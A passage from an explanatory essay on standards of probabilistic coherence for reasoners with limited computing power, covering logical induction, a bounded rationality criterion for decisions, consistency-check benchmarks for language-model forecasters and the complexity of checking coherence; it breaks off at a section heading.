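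The limit on a trader's possible losses rarely protects an incoherent reasoner, because a more cautious trader can usually exploit the same flaw. Suppose her price for an unsettled claim swings between $0.40 and $0.60 forever. One trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It profits on every round, but it could be down $38 after the second purchase and $378 after the third. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not count as exploiting her. Another trader holds at most one share at a time. It can never be down more than $0.40 and gains $0.20 on every swing, so it does exploit her. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similarly cautious trader to prove that a logical inductor's price for any sentence converges.

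The limit can be a cent or a billion dollars, and it can differ from trader to trader. This makes the definition simple, but it means the criterion doesn't specify how much a reasoner may lose.

### Why orders must change gradually with the price

A formal language that can describe computer programs can also describe the reasoner's own prices. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". If the reasoner prices it below 50 cents, it is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would profit every day, whatever price she set.

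The definition blocks this trader by requiring each order to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the order. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must order zero shares at some price in between. It might order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p, which means buying one share at 49 cents and selling one at 51. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so it can't make money.

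Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices. When a logical inductor faces a new version of the claim each day, it learns to post prices so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it. The reasoner can have accurate beliefs about her own prices only if something like continuity holds, because the abrupt trader leaves her with no stable price.

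Traders can still correct ordinary mistakes under this restriction. If A costs less than "not not A", a trader can buy A and sell "not not A", each in an amount equal to the price difference. The order shrinks smoothly to zero as the prices approach each other, and the trader doesn't need to know what A means. A trader can build its orders from fractions and from current and past prices by adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two quantities, and it can divide by any quantity kept at 1 or more. With these operations, it can approximate a rule like "buy below 40 cents" by phasing the order in over a narrow price range.

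### Why polynomial time

An efficiently computable trader works out its rule for day n in time polynomial in n, so the time allowed grows as the days pass, but not exponentially. The limit applies to writing down the rule, and the prices are filled in afterwards.

For a single claim, the time limit on traders does not protect the reasoner, because a trader that buys the same share every day needs hardly any computation. If the claim is provable and she keeps its price at 0.10 forever, this trader exploits her, whether the claim is "17 × 3 = 51" or a conjecture that took mathematicians a century to prove. She avoids this if she corrects the price soon enough after the proof appears to keep her total losses finite.

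The limit on traders' computing time matters when new claims keep arriving. Suppose the claim for day n is that the 2ⁿ-th digit of π is a 7. Known methods of computing that digit take on the order of 2ⁿ steps or more, so no known efficient trader beats a price of 0.10. If the claim is about the n-th digit instead, a program can compute the answer in time polynomial in n. A trader can then bet on the right answer, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and bet again, so a reasoner who prices every such claim at 0.10 is at fault.

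Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, because polynomial-time procedures can be combined without leaving the class, which simplifies the proofs. They note that traders limited to n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and in their 2017 summary of the theory they write that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". The framework needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list the provable statements. This is useful for anyone who wants to adapt the criterion, but it leaves open which class of traders suits a particular reasoner.

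### Finding prices that no efficient trader can exploit

This standard improves on full coherence only if some reasoner can meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some algorithm produces prices that meet the standard. Their algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one trading firm, then sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing.

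Defending against one trader is the core of the proof. The reasoner knows the trader's rule before she posts her prices, so she can look for prices at which it has nothing worth doing. She starts with any set of prices and adjusts each one by the number of shares that the trader would order:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

Adding shares to prices moves each price in the right direction, up if the trader is buying and down if it is selling. The adjusted prices always stay between 0 and 1, and the adjustment is continuous because the orders are. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube to itself sends at least one point to itself, so there must be prices that the adjustment doesn't change.

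At those prices, the trader can't make money. If it were still buying a share that cost less than $1, the adjustment would have raised the price. So it buys only at $1, when a share can never be worth more than it costs. Likewise, it sells only at $0.

| Trader's rule | Prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Always buy one share in "1 + 1 = 2" | $1 |
| Order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares in "my price today is below 50 cents" | $0.50 |
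| Buy the cheaper of A and "not not A" and sell the dearer, in proportion to the gap | Any two equal prices |

The exact solution may not consist of fractions that a computer can write down, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any outcome. Over all days, the trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, and so doesn't exploit her.

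To defend against every trader at once, the algorithm first gives each one a budget. If a trader has a budget of $5 and is already down $3 in some plausible outcome, it has $2 left there. The algorithm halves any order that could lose $4 in that outcome. If several outcomes require cuts, it makes the largest one. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

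The algorithm also needs a list of the efficiently computable traders, but there is no general way to tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. It therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, that trader does nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

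The firm then contains a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k's m-dollar copy by 2^(−k−m) and starts running that copy on day k, so it has only finitely many traders to run on any day. Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only Σ m × 2^(−k−m) = $2, summed over all k and m.

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploited the prices. One of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict its trades, and that copy's winnings would rise without limit even after the scaling. The others could cost the firm at most $2, so the firm's winnings would also rise without limit. But the reasoner chooses prices at which the firm never gains more than $1, so no such trader exists. The same reasoning puts a finite limit on what an efficiently computable trader can win if its possible losses are limited.

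The proof shows that the standard is achievable in principle, but meeting it takes a lot of computing time. Each day, the reasoner has to run a growing collection of traders and then search for suitable prices by trial and error.

### Earlier ideas about gamblers with limited resources

The idea of testing something by whether a gambler can get rich betting on it comes largely from the study of random sequences. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville considered a gambler who bets on successive coin tosses at even odds and is not allowed to go into debt. He showed that a set of infinite sequences has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy makes the gambler's capital grow without limit on every sequence in the set.

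In 1971, the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr restricted the gambler betting on a sequence to strategies that a computer could carry out, and he also studied limits on computing time. On this approach, a sequence counts as random if no permitted strategy can win an unlimited amount by betting on it. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jack Lutz used polynomial-time betting strategies to measure how common various kinds of computational problem are.

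The logical induction criterion has the same structure, with the reasoner's prices in place of the coin's even odds. The main complication is that a bet on a coin is settled at the next toss, while a share in a mathematical claim may take years to pay out, if it pays out at all. The criterion therefore has to value a trader's holdings in every plausible outcome instead of just counting its money.

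In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, the statisticians Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk base all of probability theory on betting. In their game, Forecaster announces prices, Skeptic bets at those prices, and Reality decides the outcome. They express theorems of probability as statements about what Skeptic can achieve. For example, the law of large numbers becomes the claim that Skeptic can get infinitely rich without risking bankruptcy unless the forecasts match the results on average.

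In 2005, Vovk, Shafer and Akimichi Takemura proved that Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from gaining anything if Skeptic's strategy is continuous and Forecaster knows it in advance. They called this method defensive forecasting. It is very close to the step that defends a logical inductor against a single trader. Logical induction mainly adds the setting, in which prices cover every sentence of a formal language and evidence arrives as proofs.

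Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hacking and Eells with calling for a weaker Dutch book condition, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with arguing that theories of logical uncertainty need to account for computing time. They also draw on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which combines every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory has to predict all the data, whereas a trader can contribute by spotting a single inconsistency. Their use of a market to combine these contributions follows work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who designed a learning algorithm around a prediction market in 2012.

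### The case for the criterion, and its drawbacks

The main argument for the standard is that many other desirable properties follow from it. Ramsey and de Finetti's Dutch book condition is attractive partly because the whole of probability theory follows from one simple requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues defend their standard in the same way. They collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that it has ten more, including good calibration, coherence in the limit and reasonable trust in its own future beliefs.

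If an efficient procedure can find a pattern in which claims are true, a trader can use that procedure to bet on the pattern. A reasoner who never learns the pattern will lose to that trader without limit, so a logical inductor has to learn it.

The standard also constrains probabilities more than Good's revised axiom does before a proof is found. If distant digits of π are unpredictable to efficient traders, a logical inductor learns to assign claims like "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.10, the figure that Good found natural, because a trader could profit from any lasting departure from it.

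This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important, though it is weaker than it first appears. Most of the ten properties hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves them. One of the remaining properties is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law as she sees more and more of its instances. No computable method can satisfy this and also be coherent in the limit, so its absence doesn't count against the criterion.

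The other four are more serious gaps. Two are plain failures, since the algorithm doesn't use its computing time efficiently and can't direct its effort toward the questions that matter for a decision. For example, a user interested in Goldbach's conjecture couldn't tell it to concentrate on related claims.

The third gap concerns questions about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem is proved, anything follows from its negation, and a logical inductor is not guaranteed to give sensible answers to such questions. The last gap concerns old evidence. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but only by trying every efficient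 method of detecting them, which does little to explain how people invent theories.

The biggest problem in applying the standard is probably the lack of useful guarantees about speed. A logical inductor's price for any theorem approaches $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives the day by which it will come within a given distance of $1. If there were such a formula, one could test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a day on which the sentence's price was lower than the formula allows for a theorem. The search would find a proof if the sentence is provable, and otherwise it would find such a day, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible.

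*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the related complaint that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computing she needs for a particular task. A practical theory would have to supply both. Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run but which resembles many successful techniques for combining predictions. They also suggest trying a small market of very fast traders in a limited domain, but leave open whether it would learn to respect logical patterns.

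### A similar criterion for decisions

A reasoner can make decisions with a logical inductor by choosing the option with the highest expected value at its prices. But she then has to estimate what would happen if she chose an option she will in fact reject, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee sensible estimates for such cases. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by applying a similar standard directly to choices.

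The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it picks one option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It does not learn what rewards the other options would have given. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and promise a reward.

The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may ignore it forever only if the hypothesis fails a test. The agent tests it by following its recommendation in some rounds and adding up the rewards minus the promises, and the hypothesis fails if this total falls without limit.

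Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment of x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Because the payment always matches the promise, the agent can't ignore this hypothesis forever, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.50 on average, which exceeds this promise and any other below 0.50.

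In the long run, then, the agent has to estimate at least the larger of x and 0.50. Because it can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much. To do so, it must take the bet when x is below 0.50 and the sure payment when x is above it, except in a vanishing share of rounds. Under standard decision theory, the agent would instead have to compute the digit, however long that took.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner receives the resulting reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited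 amount over time, so even one that has failed repeatedly gets more chances, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks toward zero.

This construction requires much less computation than the one for logical inductors. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent that meets the criterion can run within the same limit as the hypotheses it has to consider.

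The agent also avoids being drained of money. If in each round it can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. A similar result holds for options whose payoffs merely look random to a reasoner with limited computing power, and one version of that result uses Schnorr's definition of randomness.

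The theory also handles a choice that resembles the claim "my price today is below 50 cents". Suppose one option pays a sure 0.50, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment in that round and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all of logic would know which option it chooses and would therefore prefer the other, a contradiction. Choosing at random would be the only equivalent of a price exactly on the borderline, and Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomizing. Under their criterion, the agent learns to take the 0.50, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

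An agent can satisfy the criterion for decisions without having coherent probabilities, even in the limit, because the criterion constrains only the agent's estimates of the rewards for the options it chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor combined with randomization could be used to build an agent that satisfies the criterion. They leave open whether a modified criterion would also imply coherence.

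## The view that a fixed list of checks is enough

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2028 until 2028, so an evaluator who wants to compare AI forecasters today can instead test whether their probabilities satisfy a short list of relations, for example that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. On this view, she doesn't need to search for every Dutch book, because a forecaster whose probabilities satisfy a well-chosen list over many questions is probably competent in general. Experiments so far support only part of that assumption.

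### Errors that anyone can recognize

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for a way to find errors in AI systems whose answers people can't verify. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give them at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

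One test of the idea used chess programs, which play far better than any person, including the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. Even a beginner would understand that rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

For forecasting, the researchers put together 380 questions, most from an existing dataset called Autocast. They used them to test two OpenAI models, both now long out of date, on four rules. The first was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. The second was that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. The third was that some quantities, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, can move only one way over time. The fourth was Bayes' rule, which says that P(A given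 B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B happen together. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues then told the models to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but its violations of the paraphrase rule rose to 17.3%. Its violations of Bayes' rule also rose, by five of the 51 cases, which the researchers did not consider significant. This was limited early evidence that a model can learn to pass one check without becoming more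 consistent in general.

### Ten rules and the questions to test them

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten rules.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), where B is A in other words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
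| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Under the Cond rule, for example, a forecaster who gives a party a 0.40 chance of winning an election, and a 0.50 chance of cutting taxes if it wins, should give a 0.20 chance to both happening.

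The starting questions came from three sources. The researchers took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and mid-August 2024. They used language models to write another 2,621 from news articles of July and August 2024. News mostly reports things that happened, so questions drawn from it tend to resolve yes. To offset this, a model also wrote variants about other companies or places, such as Ford instead of Tesla, and a model with internet access looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. The third source was invented questions about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

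GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then combined these questions into sets that fit each rule. For rules that need two or more starting questions, a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant. They did this to avoid combining unrelated questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040.

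A language model then rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. Its instructions warned against inferences that are easy to mistake for valid ones. For example, if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia has at least 3 billion people, because that depends on the size of the world's population. Because a language model did the checking, some apparent violations are probably faults in the questions.

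Each question went to the forecaster in a separate query, which greatly affects the results. When Andrews and Sarkar put an event and its complement in the same prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent over the whole set of 14 events. It became less coherent when they paired events where neither implied the other.

### A market maker that raises its price

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each rule, so there was no principled way to add up or compare the scores. Paleka and colleagues replaced these formulas with a single measure, the profit that a bettor can guarantee against a logarithmic market maker. The market maker is an automatic trader that raises its price as people buy and lowers it as people sell. Each additional share costs more than the last, so the bettor's profit is finite even without a separate limit on stakes.

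A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to r makes ln r − ln p dollars if the claim turns out true, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it turns out false, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if he moves a price from 0.50 to 0.60, he gains 18 cents if the claim is true and loses 22 cents if it is false. A bet on a conditional question is void if the condition fails.

These payoffs are differences in the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. The bettor's guaranteed profit is therefore also how much the forecaster's total score would be guaranteed to improve if the forecaster used the bettor's prices. This connects the measure to the accuracy argument for coherence as well as to the betting argument.

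For the negation rule, let p be the price of A and q the price of "not A". The bettor moves them to r and 1 − r, which sum to 1. If A happens, he makes 2 ln r − ln p − ln(1 − q). If it doesn't, he makes 2 ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) − ln q. Raising r increases the first amount and reduces the second, so his guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. Solving for r gives

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

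| Prices of A and "not A" | √(p(1 − q)) | √((1 − p)q) | Sum | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.447 | 0.548 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.939 | 0.033 | 0.972 | 0.057 |

Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10, and the arbitrage profit from a linear program would be 0.05 for each. The second pair scores more than five times as badly on the logarithmic measure because that measure depends on odds. In the second pair, a price of 0.01 for "not A" implies odds of 99 to 1 on A, whereas a price of 0.89 for A implies odds of about 8 to 1. The odds on A implied by the first pair are much closer, at 2 to 3 and 1 to 1. This sensitivity to odds seems right for many purposes, since an insurer would care a great deal whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 11%.

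### How much inconsistency to forgive

A model may put a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues did not want to count that as a serious fault. They therefore counted a violation only if the bettor's guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a total of 110% to win the presidency. Prices of 0.50 and 0.51 guarantee a profit of only 0.0001, so they pass. The threshold is stricter for prices near 0 or 1. Prices of 0.01 and 0.96 fail, although their sum is only 0.03 short of 1.

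Their second measure, which they call frequentist, builds in an allowance for noise. Imagine a forecaster who runs an accurate simulation of the world many times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. Her probabilities contain sampling error, so they rarely add up exactly. The measure divides the observed gap by the amount of error to expect. For negation,

violation = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

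where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The threshold is 0.129, which a forecaster with 400 runs per question would exceed only about 1% of the time. Prices of 0.50 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.143 and fail. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.303, so this measure also treats it as the worse of the two.

The choice of 400 runs is not based on how much any real model's answers vary, and the allowance is probably too generous for some models. Fluri and colleagues asked the same questions repeatedly and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. The allowance is even harder to justify for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied in the stock experiment.

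### Results for the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested models current in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 family, most of them both with and without instructions to reason first. The table gives failure rates for o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, and the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency on each check and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. All figures use the market-maker measure.

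| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
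| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The table as a whole is much less impressive than its correlation of 0.92 for conditional forecasts. The researchers used at most 15 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model, and dropped any that did worse than answering 50% every time. With 15 independent forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to differ clearly from zero, and only the correlations for And, Cond and CondCond do so on both sets of questions.

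Models that do better on one task also tend to do better on others. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten checks combined. The frequentist measure had higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

The checks probably differ partly because a forecaster can pass some of them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By the formulas above, she also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or. She fails only But, Cond and CondCond, which have the three highest correlations on the news questions. On Cond, her answers imply that 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, a violation of 0.069, about seven times the threshold. An evaluator who can run only a few checks should probably start with the conditional ones.

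The questions about 2028 became a separate benchmark, with 900 starting questions and 300 sets for each of the ten rules. GPT-4o, reasoning before it answered, failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the Cond checks and 7% of the Consequence checks. A model that has seen these questions in training gains no direct advantage, because there are no answers to memorize. A developer could still train a model to pass, so the researchers suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

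### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

The bettor's calculation also produces a set of consistent prices. Paleka and colleagues use this calculation in ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around an ordinary forecaster. For each question, the program generates related questions, asks the forecaster about all of them, calculates the consistent prices and returns the one for the original question.

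This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.50, a paraphrase of it 0.60, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.70. The program combines the first two into about 0.55 and the last two into about 0.65, so the original question and its paraphrase still get different answers. Wrapping the program around itself several times brings the answers closer together, but the number of model calls rises quickly. With all ten rules, one pass takes 49 calls to a language model, and four levels take nearly 6 million, which costs about $2,500 per question. The researchers therefore tried only a few combinations, using GPT-4o-mini. These are the results on the news questions after four levels or, for ExpEvidence, four successive corrections.

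| Rule used for correction | Failures of that rule, before and after | Average violation over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43%, 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27%, 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 43%, 6% and 27%, 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 27%, 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation raised the forecaster's failure rate on the And rule from 20% to 65% and made its forecasts less accurate. Across all versions, the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on rules the correction did not use.

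The ExpEvidence version is a partial exception, since its average violation fell on all ten rules and its accuracy improved slightly. That version adjusts each forecast in light of several other questions, so the benefit may come from considering more information. The researchers suggest comparing it with a model that simply thinks about the related questions before answering, which would help test this explanation.

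### The checks on newer forecasters

Training on outcomes improves consistency on most of the rules but not all. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the 2028 benchmark to compare Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with OpenForecaster-8B, the same model after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The training did not target consistency, yet arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and frequentist violations by 4%. Arbitrage violations fell by 75% on And, 67% on Consequence and 33% on Paraphrase, but rose on Negation, the simplest rule on the list.

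Other groups have used consistency to build forecasters as well as to test them. Andrews cites a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to reward consistency during training, and a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues in which a supervising agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) builds on this work and uses ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, so accuracy on it depends on events that have yet to happen.

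Researchers still disagree about how AI forecasters compare with people. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues thought language models were probably worse. By 2024, several groups claimed their systems could match human forecasts on sites like Metaculus. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar cited studies from 2024 and 2025 and wrote that ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models, perform about as well as groups of people.

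Paleka and coauthors argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that such claims are hard to trust. Most tests use past events, and information about what happened can leak into them. In earlier benchmarks, a model could deduce the answers to a significant share of the questions without forecasting. A model may also have access to the human forecasts it is competing with. It is plausible that the best AI systems forecast about as well as groups of people, but the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

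Consistency checks avoid some of these problems because they don't need outcomes, but leaked outcomes can still distort them. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a model that had memorized what happened would be perfectly coherent, so a test on past events can overstate how consistent its real forecasts are. Questions about the future, like those in the 2028 benchmark, avoid this problem.

### Combinations outside the list

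The list omits some useful tests. Paleka and colleagues mention asking a forecaster which of two events is more likely and comparing its answer with the probabilities it stated. They also mention the rule about one-way change over time, which they dropped because they used only yes-or-no questions.

The larger gap is that a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible combinations of questions. In principle, three of the ten rules (Paraphrase, Negation and But) are enough for full coherence. A forecaster who satisfied them for every combination of a finite set of events would give impossible events probability 0 and certain events probability 1, and her probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens would be the sum of her probabilities for each. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of events.

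Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.40. A bettor who sells her one share in each candidate at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out $1. Yet the forecaster can pass every check on any two of the candidates by giving 0.80 to "one of these two wins" and 0 to "both win". The checks on the list would reveal her error only if someone paired "the third candidate wins" with "neither of the first two wins", and a program that rewords one question at a time is unlikely to produce that pair.

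A forecaster trained on a fixed set of checks could learn to pass them while remaining inconsistent elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues suggest countering this with an adversary, a second AI system that picks the checks it predicts the forecaster will fail. The chess experiments give some reason to think this would work. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions where Leela's evaluations would be inconsistent, instead of choosing positions at random, they found fewer small discrepancies but up to nine times as many large ones. Paleka and colleagues also suggest a less demanding precaution, which is to draw a few checks at random for each question during training.

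## The view that only Dutch books on a few related claims count

The fourth standard counts a Dutch book only if it involves a few logically related claims, say two or three, at a single moment. An evaluator can apply this standard to one list of probabilities, whereas the logical induction criterion concerns what traders can win over infinitely many days.

### How hard it is to check everything

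Checking whether a set of prices is coherent is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly verify a "yes" given the right evidence. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time method for one would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. A proof would show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, does not equal NP.

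*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument that deciding whether prices are coherent is NP-complete. If the prices are coherent, some distribution over a small number of outcomes matches them, and it can be checked with simple arithmetic, so the problem is in NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP. If the reasoner prices every claim at $1, her prices are coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the question to the logician George Boole and the proof of NP-completeness to a 1988 paper by Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou.

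According to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, the problem remains as hard even if each claim joins at most two basic events, as "not both A and B" does. Suppose a reasoner prices 200 claims and knows of many pairs that can't both be true. A bettor can profit if he finds a group in which every pair conflicts and the prices add up to more than $1, because he can sell her one share of each claim and pay out at most $1. Finding a large group of conflicting claims like this is the clique problem, which is famously hard.

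Exact pricing of combined bets is harder still. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, studied the logarithmic market maker, the automatic trader whose payoffs Paleka and colleagues used to score consistency checks. They considered bets on combinations of yes-or-no events and on orderings, such as the finishing order of a horse race. Computing the market maker's exact prices is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem instead of finding one. Before anyone has traded, for example, the market maker treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the price of a combined claim is the share of outcomes in which it is true, and computing that share amounts to counting those outcomes.

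Chen and colleagues found that this holds even under severe restrictions on what people may bet on, including some under which a computer could match traders' orders in polynomial time. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to a wider class of automatic market makers.

These results concern checking prices and following one particular pricing rule, so they don't show that a bounded reasoner can't be coherent. If the basic events are logically independent, she can pick one outcome at random, price every claim that is true in it at $1, and price the rest at $0. Her prices are coherent but useless. The difficulty arises when she wants prices that reflect her evidence, or when somebody else wants to check them.

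### Traders limited to k claims

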